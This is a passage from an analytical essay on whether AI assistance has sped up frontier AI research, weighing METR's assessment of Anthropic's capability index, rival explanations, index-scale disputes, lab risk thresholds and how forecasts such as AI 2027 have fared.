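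Outsiders can't check how METR weighed all this evidence, because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on the missing material. Bot Mutiny lists some of what METR saw but couldn't describe, including intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the argument. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports some disagreement within METR's team.

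### What else can steepen a line

The AECI measures research output. Its slope can rise because more research effort goes in, or because each unit of effort produces more progress. AI assistance and hiring both add effort, while a new training method can make progress easier without anybody working faster. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks reinforcement learning caused some of the recent speed-up in this second way.

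The obvious rival explanation for the acceleration is computing power. If training compute grows by the same factor every year, and each doubling adds about the same number of points, the index rises in a straight line. Compute would therefore make the index accelerate only if compute growth itself sped up. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and was confident that faster compute growth had not caused the acceleration.

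That left AI assistance and a mixture of other causes. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. The pace was 1.9 times its old level, and attributing 80% of the 0.9 increase to AI gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues used in their forecasts. METR thought other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the line first steepened.

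Estimates of labour uplift offer a rough check on the 80%. Redwood Research's formula converts an uplift into a progress speed-up, which can then be compared with METR's 1.9:

| Estimate of labour uplift, spring 2026 | Progress speed-up from AI | Share of the measured acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research: 1.55 | 1.2 times | About a fifth |
| Kwa: 2.5 | 1.4 times | About half |
| Anthropic's staff: 4 | 1.8 times | About 85% |

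METR's 80% therefore requires an uplift near the top of the spring estimates. An uplift that high is possible, since Anthropic's models had improved by October, but relying on it means that the slope and the attribution don't independently confirm each other. Someone who believes Redwood Research's lower figure still needs another explanation for most of the acceleration.

The same formula supports METR's view of late 2025. Around August 2025, Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of only 1.25, which would speed up progress by about 9%. Faster research also takes time to show up in a finished model, so AI assistance could hardly have caused most of a break in October. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April 2026. After interviewing the people involved, it attributed the gains it could identify to human research.

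The interviews with researchers were mixed too. Of the 11 researchers METR quoted, dprkay counts two who named hiring as one of the main causes of the acceleration. Another favoured a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. According to Chan and Huamani, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". If AI caused the acceleration, it did so by helping people do research, well before full automation.

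### One large model

Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus. Training a larger model can produce a one-time jump in capability without making later progress faster. Anthropic calculated in April that Mythos Preview was 5.8 AECI points above its previous trend, while Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it. Both Anthropic models should have benefited from much the same research, so the difference suggests that size mattered.

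A single jump can look like a steeper slope. Suppose Anthropic's models had kept gaining 15 points a year, except that every model from April 2026 onwards scored an extra 5.8 points. If the trend lines before and after October 2025 have to meet at that date, and the models are spread evenly over the following year, the best-fitting second line rises by about 21.5 points a year, or 1.4 times the underlying pace. A jump of this size would produce nearly half of the acceleration METR measured.

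Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that a single jump could explain the public models' results, but argues that it can't explain those of the unreleased models. An earlier Anthropic system card gave an estimate of about 1.7 times, and adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9 times. If Mythos had been a one-time jump, the later models should have lowered the estimate.

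dprkay tried combinations of a jump and a change of slope on METR's chart. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. Since researchers need time to benefit from a new model, dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, and got 1.69. On this account some acceleration remains after the jump, but less than a doubling. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2.

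Leaving out the Mythos class altogether doesn't remove the acceleration either. dprkay's fit to the remaining models rose by almost 35 points a year, faster than the line for the Mythos models. That difference can't last, because the smaller models would soon overtake the larger ones. Anthropic may have trained the smaller models on the outputs of the larger one, which would let them catch up quickly for a while. Part of the Opus models' acceleration would then come from the original jump, so the two effects are hard to separate from a chart.

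### The same speed-up, a year late

A doubling of the index's slope isn't by itself evidence that AI is speeding up research. The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 more than doubled the yearly rise in the best public ECI score, before coding agents were much use. Popst, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, puts that acceleration at least 18 months before AI coding help made a difference to researchers.

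nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still in use in November 2026, goes further. When the public index is split by company, the 2024 acceleration turns out to belong to OpenAI, whose models then led the field. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore had one doubling, at different times, and the field did not double its pace twice. nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's break shouldn't be the same speed-up from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later.

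The scores that Epoch AI had published by summer 2026 make a rough test possible. Each slope below runs between two models, one chosen from near the start of a period and one from near its end:

| Company and period | Starting model | Ending model | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before reasoning models | GPT-4, June 2023 version (121.9) | GPT-4o, May 2024 (128.8) | 7.5 |
| OpenAI, with reasoning models | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 (161.7) | 15.6 |
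| Anthropic, before the break | Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 (126.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | 12.9 |
| Anthropic, after the break | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 (146.9) | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 (162.5) | 22.4 |

The pattern matches the one nostalgebraist describes, with a ratio of 2.1 for OpenAI and 1.7 for Anthropic, but these ratios depend heavily on which models start and end each series. Starting OpenAI's series with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a higher score, would cut its early slope to 2.2 points a year and raise its ratio to 7. Ending Anthropic's series twelve days earlier, with Claude Opus 4.8, would reduce its ratio to 1.3. Fable 5 belongs to the same class as Mythos, so the possible jump affects the public data as well.

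OpenAI provides a comparison, because coding agents should have helped it too if they caused Anthropic's break in late 2025. Its models' rate of improvement hardly changed, from 14.8 points a year between o1-mini and GPT-5 to 16.5 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. But OpenAI's agents only began working more hours than its staff in June 2026, so this series may end just before any effect would appear. OpenAI now has its own version of the ECI, which could help show whether a second acceleration followed.

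One difficulty for nostalgebraist's explanation is that Anthropic's slope stayed about the same for seven months after it released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025. The explanation works only if Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning much later than it first used it. METR saw data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it could probably judge this, but outsiders can't. Ruling out faster growth in total training compute doesn't settle the question, because a company can shift compute between kinds of training while the total stays on trend.

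A speed-up from shifting training compute to reinforcement learning should also be temporary. If a company raises reinforcement learning's share of its training compute from 1% to 50%, the share doubles more than five times, but it can then double only once more. Popst expects a temporary acceleration because AI companies are scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share is already very high.

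The explanations therefore lead to different predictions about the next few years of the index:

| Main cause | What Anthropic's index should do next | Difficulty for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One larger class of model | Return to about 15 points a year | Recent internal models raised the estimated slope |
| Reinforcement learning scaled up late | Stay steep for a while, then flatten | Anthropic's first reasoning model brought no break |
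| AI speeding up research | Keep getting steeper as the models improve | The break came when reported uplift was still small |

More than one of these explanations may be true. Reinforcement learning and a larger model could have started the acceleration, and AI assistance could have continued it, which would fit METR's view that other factors mattered more at the start. A single straight line fitted after the break can't show such a change in cause.

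### A steady index doesn't rule out AI help

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. The following month, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that the lab's Koray Kavukcuoglu had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

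These statements need not conflict. Because ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort just to keep the index rising at the same rate. AI might be supplying much of that extra effort, and the index would still rise in a straight line. A slope test compares the current rate of progress with the past rate, but people who ask what AI contributes usually want to know how much slower progress would be without it. The test can therefore miss a large contribution from AI, and it can also lead people to credit AI with gains that came from other sources.

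Davidson points out that the acceleration is just as important even if AI didn't cause it. If extra effort didn't cause it, each unit of effort must now produce more progress. That would strengthen the feedback loop once AI supplies more of the effort.

### Are the steps on the scale equal?

"Twice as fast" compares a gain of 29 points with a gain of 15. That comparison makes sense only if a point represents the same increase in capability everywhere on the scale, just as a metre is the same length everywhere on a running track. Gregory Lewis objects that this isn't guaranteed for an index, because the size of a point depends on the statistical model used to turn benchmark scores into capabilities.

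Suppose three models released a year apart have index scores of 130, 145 and 174, a gain of 15 points in the first year and 29 in the second. Renumbering the scale to give the middle model 152 stretches the part below it and squeezes the part above. The models keep their order, but the gain becomes 22 points in each year. If every benchmark's curve changes to match, both scales predict the same benchmark scores, so no benchmark result could show which scale is right.

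Supporters of the index can defend the original numbering as simpler, because it gives every benchmark a symmetrical S-shaped curve, whereas the new numbering makes the curves of all benchmarks near the middle model lopsided in the same way. Simplicity is a reasonable ground for choosing a scale, but Ho and colleagues predicted scores about as well with straight lines as with logistic curves, so the data can't support a precise ratio of 1.9.

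When two developers cover the same range of an index, their speeds can be compared however the points within that range are spaced. OpenAI's best public models went from an ECI of 147.1 in April 2025 to 161.7 in April 2026, in just over a year. Anthropic's went from 146.9 in September 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, in a little over eight months. Anthropic therefore covered almost the same range about 1.5 times as fast, though it had the advantage of going second, when others had already shown what was possible.

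OpenAI's record is also some evidence against a fault in the scale. If points above 147 were unusually easy to gain, the scores of OpenAI's models should have risen faster after reaching that level. Instead, they rose about 18 points a year from o1-mini to o3, which scored 147.1, and about 14 a year afterwards. So the public scale probably didn't cause Anthropic's break, though the AECI uses different benchmarks and its scale could have its own faults.

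dprkay raises another possibility, that an index tends to form straight lines because people design new benchmarks in response to what models can do. If so, the index would hide gradual changes in pace. Saturated benchmarks could hide them too, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated.

Lewis's objection applies only partly to METR's time horizon, which is measured in human working time, a unit that doesn't depend on the statistical model. An eight-hour task takes a person twice as long as a four-hour task, regardless of what AI can do. If the doubling time falls from seven months to 3.6, critics can dispute the timings and the tasks, but they can't attribute the fall to an arbitrary choice of scale.

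One can still ask why each doubling of the time horizon should count as an equal step. Measured in hours, steady doubling is already an acceleration, since going from one hour to two adds one hour and going from 16 to 32 adds 16. Progress looks constant only after METR takes logarithms. Doublings aren't always equal steps in difficulty for AI, as Fithian found for tasks of two to 30 minutes. Fithian's correction converts human time into difficulty for AI and gives better predictions, but it estimates that difficulty with item response theory, the same family of methods as the ECI. The correction therefore brings back some of the dependence on a statistical model that the time horizon had avoided.

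The time horizon and the index can be checked against each other. Ho and colleagues' formula translated the ECI's earlier pace into a doubling of the horizon about every four months. If the formula still holds, twice that pace should give a doubling every two months, and METR's ratio of 1.4 for all developers should give one every 2.9 months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling every 3.6 months, which is slower than both. Their figure covers public models on a new set of tasks, so it doesn't contradict METR's result for Anthropic, but it doesn't suggest that the whole field has doubled its pace.

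### When twice as fast becomes a threshold

The difference between 1.7 and 2 matters in practice mainly because Anthropic made a doubling one of its risk thresholds. According to Cotra, the July 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy sets two conditions for this threshold. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

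Uncertainty about the slope affects these conditions. METR's main estimate is just below 2, and its interval extends well above and below that. METR's figures give about 1.7 if only AI's share counts, but the second condition may not require AI to account for the whole doubling. The ratio also depends on the baseline. With the AECI rising by 29 points a year, an earlier rate of 14.5 would put Anthropic exactly at the threshold, while an earlier rate of 17 would give a ratio of 1.7. Because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, a trend that is still getting steeper could meet the first condition before the rate has doubled.

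Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had made its research much faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered an overall acceleration above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

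This was a rapid change from April, when Anthropic said that doubling progress would take about ten times the labour uplift it observed. Either the uplift had risen enormously by summer, or Anthropic had greatly underestimated in April how much uplift speeds up progress. The second seems more likely, since an uplift of 40 would have been hard to miss inside the company.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its July 15 models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Chan and Huamani report METR's opinion that the public report understated the acceleration. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing in November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't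 seen the unredacted report, thought the published evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a higher bar for speed. One way to reach its "Critical" level is to make a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. The improvement from o1 to o3 took four months and added 4.4 points to the public ECI, so OpenAI would need a gain of that size roughly every four weeks. The lower "High" level is instead defined as AI whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant.

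Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) also uses both kinds of definition. One of its levels is reached when AI has substantially accelerated AI progress from historical rates, though the framework sets no fixed multiple. Another is reached when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a comparable cost. A company can check the second kind of definition without an index whose steps are equal, but it has to find out whether AI could do the team's work.

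## How forecasts built on each measure have fared

No forecast of full research automation has reached its predicted date yet, so nobody can say which measure best predicts when it will happen. But forecasters have also made many smaller interim predictions, and the outcomes of some are now known.

Such predictions can fail because the forecaster misjudges how fast a score will rise or what a given score means for research. Suppose someone predicts that AI will double a company's pace of research once time horizons reach 40 hours, and that this will happen in 2027. The forecaster misjudged the rise in scores if horizons reach 40 hours in 2026, and misjudged what the score means if they reach 40 hours and research goes no faster. The two errors can also cancel out, so a correct date wouldn't prove that either judgement was sound.

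### Predicting the score

In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.5 then led at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 pointed to slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Within weeks, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and agents were completing some very precisely specified projects, such as a C compiler, that would take a person weeks or months. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

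The January forecast now looks better than the March one. Extending METR's November figure of up to 27 hours at the current pace gives about 35 hours at the end of December, within the January forecast's range. At that pace, horizons would not reach 100 hours until June 2027. The comparison is imperfect because METR had moved to harder tasks by November, and the old ones might have given a longer horizon. Still, the 12-hour estimate behind the March revision was very uncertain, and a forecaster who updates on every new point near the top of a test suite will often overcorrect.

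A forecast can depend as much on the curve fitted to the data as on the latest data point. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (February 2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's time horizons and found that growth had already passed its inflection point, after which such a curve flattens. The horizons METR has reported since then show no slowdown.

More often, forecasters underestimated progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed predictions by experts, superforecasters (forecasters with an excellent record on geopolitical questions), company leaders and himself. In August 2025, Todd had predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score had reached 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Todd's prediction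 of six hours looked on track. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as small. On the S-shaped curve behind the ECI, that rise takes nearly as much added capability as a rise from 10% to 20%, and about 3.5 times as much as one from 10% to 12%. Forecasters can avoid the second mistake by extrapolating an index and converting the result into a percentage.

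Forecasters didn't underestimate every benchmark, though. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) reports that respondents to one survey expected a best score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual best was 81%. On LiveCodeBench Pro, another programming test, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026, and models reached 53% a year early. These forecasts missed in opposite directions, and neither miss is much evidence about coding ability in general. That is a good reason to forecast a pooled score, or at least a suite as broad as METR's.

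An older failure came from relying on one narrow task. Before METR's time horizon existed, Cotra forecast advanced AI from trends in computing power. A commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective that found her spending and hardware estimates fairly close, but her estimate of algorithmic progress far too low, at 30% a year instead of 200%. The 30% figure came mainly from a study of AlexNet, an image-recognition system.

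### Predicting what a score means

Mathematics gives the clearest example of the second error. Todd put a 7% chance on AI solving a famous open problem by December 2027, partly because he hadn't expected FrontierMath to saturate so fast, and partly because he thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers had given a median date of about 2054 for this kind of result. The gap between benchmarks and real work in mathematics was smaller than expected, but this is weak evidence about choosing research directions, because a computer can't check those choices the way it can check a proof.

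Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) made the two judgements separately. The first was that models were unlikely to reach 80% reliability on one-month tasks by the start of 2028. The second was that, even if they did, the step from there to full automation of AI research was unlikely to happen in time. The first judgement has held up so far. If the best 80% horizon is now between 2 and 5.4 hours, as METR's 50% horizons suggest, a doubling every 3.6 months would bring it to one working month between May and October 2028. The second judgement remains open, and forecasters now disagree about it most.

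In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute tried to identify in advance which test results would change people's minds. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports a pilot study in which eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters estimated the probability that AI progress would triple in speed. This meant that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in a two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines hardware with better algorithms, so a model trained with twice the computing power, using methods that need half as much for the same result, counts as a fourfold increase.

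| Condition | Experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 8% |
| AI beats human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects | 20.5% | 18% |

The superforecasters would have more than doubled their estimate after seeing AI win at month-long projects, while the experts would hardly have changed theirs. Both groups agreed that they would learn little from seeing AI beat people on RE-Bench's day-long problems, since many already expected this by 2027. If a panel of experts had agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group would have considered a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would have remained much more sceptical.

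With so few participants, a few different answers could have shifted the medians substantially. The study's forecasts can't be scored yet, because the question stays open until 2029 and METR's estimate for Anthropic was a doubling, not a tripling. But the study does show that a score does little to resolve disagreement when people dispute what it means, since the eight experts could have known the result of the month-long test in advance and kept almost the same forecast.

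### A scenario that was late and early at once

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, contains enough numerical predictions for its authors to grade. In its *Takeoff Forecast*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and makes algorithmic progress five times as fast. A superhuman coder is an AI that does the job of the best human coder, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies.

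Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that progress on the quantitative metrics was about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they combined them.

The average hides large differences:

| Metric | *AI 2027* | What happened |
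|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | A central run of the scenario's model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |

Even the time-horizon result depends on which line counts as the forecast. The group's original published graph contained an error, and progress was 66% as fast as that graph showed.

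AI's contribution to software research was also behind pace, but mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year. Forecasters can check a benchmark score when the date arrives, but to check a forecast of AI's contribution to research, they may also have to revise their estimate of the starting point.

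Then, in November 2026, the same scenario looked too slow. Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was making research 1.7 times as fast. *AI 2027* doesn't reach that level until about April 2027, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. If METR is right, AI sped up research by this much about five months earlier than the scenario predicted, although most of the measurable scores had been late.

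Naam finds an error in the other direction. The hours that *AI 2027* projected at 80% success were 111 times OpenAI's internal figure. Accounting for differences in whose time each organisation estimates, and for tasks that nobody could complete, would shrink this ratio, as it does Naam's 33-fold one. Even so, the projected hours were a poor guide to how much work a company could hand over unsupervised, although the scenario's forecast of METR's score was close in 2025.

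### Three methods and one answer

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts repeatedly over the following year. In December 2025, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A significant part of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation.

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving earlier again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called METR's time horizon "the best individual piece of evidence" for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws. They had adopted METR's revised task suite, added new models and shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Kokotajlo, also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, cut the 80% horizon that an Automated Coder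 would need from three years to one, a change unrelated to how fast the measured time horizon was rising.

In August the group kept using the horizon but gave more weight to coding uplift. The horizon threshold for an Automated Coder was unknown, and people disagreed strongly about how sharply the horizon trend would bend upwards, which could change the forecast enormously. Uplift was harder to measure, but its threshold was less uncertain.

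The third method used the leading AI company's annualised revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The forecasters extended this relationship and guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to count, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company reserves for customers. The forecasters therefore assumed that growth would soon slow.

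| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder, November 2027 | Automated Coder, January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, probably in 2027 |

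In August, Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same date, and took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement was weak evidence because he had guessed the inputs to each method, and the group admitted that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. The methods also had much in common. Each set the capability level at which an Automated Coder would exist, and the same model then calculated when AI would reach it. If capability rose faster than the model assumed, all three dates would be too late.

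Lifland gave an 80% range of June 2027 to October 2070 for the arrival of an Automated Coder. Less than three months later, he and his colleagues all expected a more demanding milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down.

### The speed-up that the model had made unlikely

METR's assessment was the biggest single reason for the November change. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues then tried several ways of forecasting a Superhuman AI Researcher:

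| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The earliest date deserves the least trust. The forecasters ran their model many times with different assumptions and discarded the runs that didn't match METR's figures. With Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than one run in 25 would remain. Those runs were right about November, but when so few runs match, even those may not be reliable about what follows. Also requiring the runs to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 made the predicted date later, because it ruled out many runs with very fast growth.

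The group's main error in August was probably to underestimate how much models already helped researchers, rather than to misjudge the growth rate. On Kokotajlo's numbers, coding uplift would have grown from 2 to about 2.5 by November. Even if that uplift had applied to all research work, Redwood Research's formula would convert it to a progress speed-up of only about 1.4, or about 1.5 at the faster growth rate that Anthropic's surveys suggested. A speed-up of 1.7 requires an uplift of about 3.7, and a wrong growth rate can't produce that gap in three months.

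They also underestimated how fast the score would rise. Their model started from an ECI of 161 and assumed growth of 15 points a year, which gives about 164.5 by November 9, when Claude Fable 5.2 set its record of 174. Epoch AI's change of method may explain about three points of the difference. The jump came too late to explain much of what METR found in October, unless Anthropic had been using the new model internally for some time.

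Davidson similarly concluded that he had underestimated how much extra research labour a company gets from a given rise in the ECI. The December 2025 model lowered the forecast for speed-ups before full automation, and that revision now looks mistaken.

The November forecast is hard to reconcile with how the group used the time horizon in April. At the current pace, the best 80% horizon would be between about 26 and 71 hours at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had thought an Automated Coder would need a horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. If one arrives by the end of 2027 and the trend hasn't sharply accelerated, that requirement was at least 28 times too long. The April estimates of the current doubling time, 4 and 4.5 months, were quite close to the 3.6 months METR reported in November.

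All of this assumes METR's guess about AI's share is right. If Anthropic's pace was only 1.3 times its old level, which METR wouldn't have found surprising, an 80% share would mean AI caused a speed-up of 1.24 times, and there would be nothing for the August model to explain.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that forecasters updated too quickly. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute. Redwood Research's formula implies that doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any help from AI. A company whose researchers have become more productive should want to give them more chips, so experiment compute is likely to grow faster than its trend.

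Tadepalli also used the formula to test high estimates of uplift. If AI made researchers seven times faster at everything, Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing frontier AI. OpenAI's researchers would typically have given up only 30% of their team's compute, which implies an uplift of about 1.3 and a progress speed-up of 1.10 to 1.12. The question's alternative was GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful, so the answer understates the benefit compared with having no AI. Tadepalli also expects the true effect to be higher.

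Mowshowitz thought the new forecasts moved in the right direction but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He thought many of the revisions were overdue, since OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing their internal pace for months. When forecasters move a forecast by years after one report, the change reflects how they had been weighing their evidence as much as it reflects the report.

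### Why a point on the index is now worth more

The group looked for its mistake in both the model's inputs and its structure, but called this analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. It did conclude that software research uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes the search for better algorithms and training methods, must recently have been growing by a larger factor with each ECI point.

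Uplift starts near 1, so the factor by which each index point multiplies it must have been close to 1 for weaker models and must have risen since. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 1.25 in one survey and 4 about seven months later, a 3.2-fold increase. If the factor had been constant, then going down the index from the first survey by the number of points gained between the surveys would give an uplift of 0.39. Work would have taken more than two and a half times as long with AI, and people would have stopped using it. Staff may exaggerate, but the argument works for any rapid rise from near 1.

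An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose AI added nothing to software research a year ago, and that the index has since risen by 20 points while uplift has gone from 1 to 2. On average, each point multiplied uplift by about 1.035. If the percentage gain per point rose steadily from zero, the latest points each added about 7%. There are then three ways to continue:

| Assumption about each further point | Uplift after 20 more points | Uplift after 40 more points |
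|---|---|---|
| Same percentage gain as last year's average | 4 | 8 |
| Same percentage gain as the latest points | 8 | 32 |
| Percentage gain keeps rising at the same rate | 16 | 512 |

Lifland and colleagues used the third assumption. They got December 2027 when they took the staff's reports of uplift as accurate, and July 2027 when they assumed no meaningful automation a year earlier. The second date is earlier because the whole speed-up must then fit into one year's points, so the gain per point rises more steeply.

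The third assumption is the riskiest. In the three-number model, the excess of uplift over 1 doubles at regular intervals. If the index climbs steadily, the percentage gain in uplift per index point also rises at first, but it levels off once uplift is well above 1. Both models fit a short record that begins with uplift near 1, but their forecasts diverge later, when they matter most.

A fixed conversion from ECI to automation therefore can't work. Ten points might have made almost no difference to researchers in 2024 and a very large one in 2026, and AI could rapidly take over research while the index rose in a straight line. A forecaster can still use the index to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability, but needs separate measurements of uplift to estimate how much that level would help researchers. Changing the scale wouldn't remove the difficulty. Stretching the top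 of the index could make the gain per point constant, but the forecaster would then have to predict how long the index would keep climbing at its new, steeper rate.

### No side-by-side test

Nobody appears to have compared the accuracy of index-based and horizon-based forecasts of the same outcome. The AI Futures Project's record can't provide that comparison because its forecasts combine both measures. The project used the time horizon to decide how capable an Automated Coder must be, then tracked capability on a scale that it translates directly into ECI points.

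The public data would make a fair comparison difficult. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited the evidence behind dated forecasts as of August 2026. Of 62 selected models, only seven had both a published estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. METR's horizon programme supplied 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the sample, so forecasts that appear to confirm one another may depend on the same tasks and errors.

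Revising a test after a forecast is made can also change the forecast's score. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured on both the original and the revised suite. Each doubling on the original suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the revised one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. At that ratio, someone who correctly predicted eightfold growth on the original suite would seem too cautious, because the revised suite would show about 12-fold growth.

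A proper test would start with two forecasts of one company's labour uplift a year ahead, one calculated from the ECI and the other from the time horizon. Each forecaster would have to state the predicted score and its conversion to uplift separately. After a year, the company would measure uplift the same way as before, and each forecaster could see whether any error came from the predicted score or the conversion.
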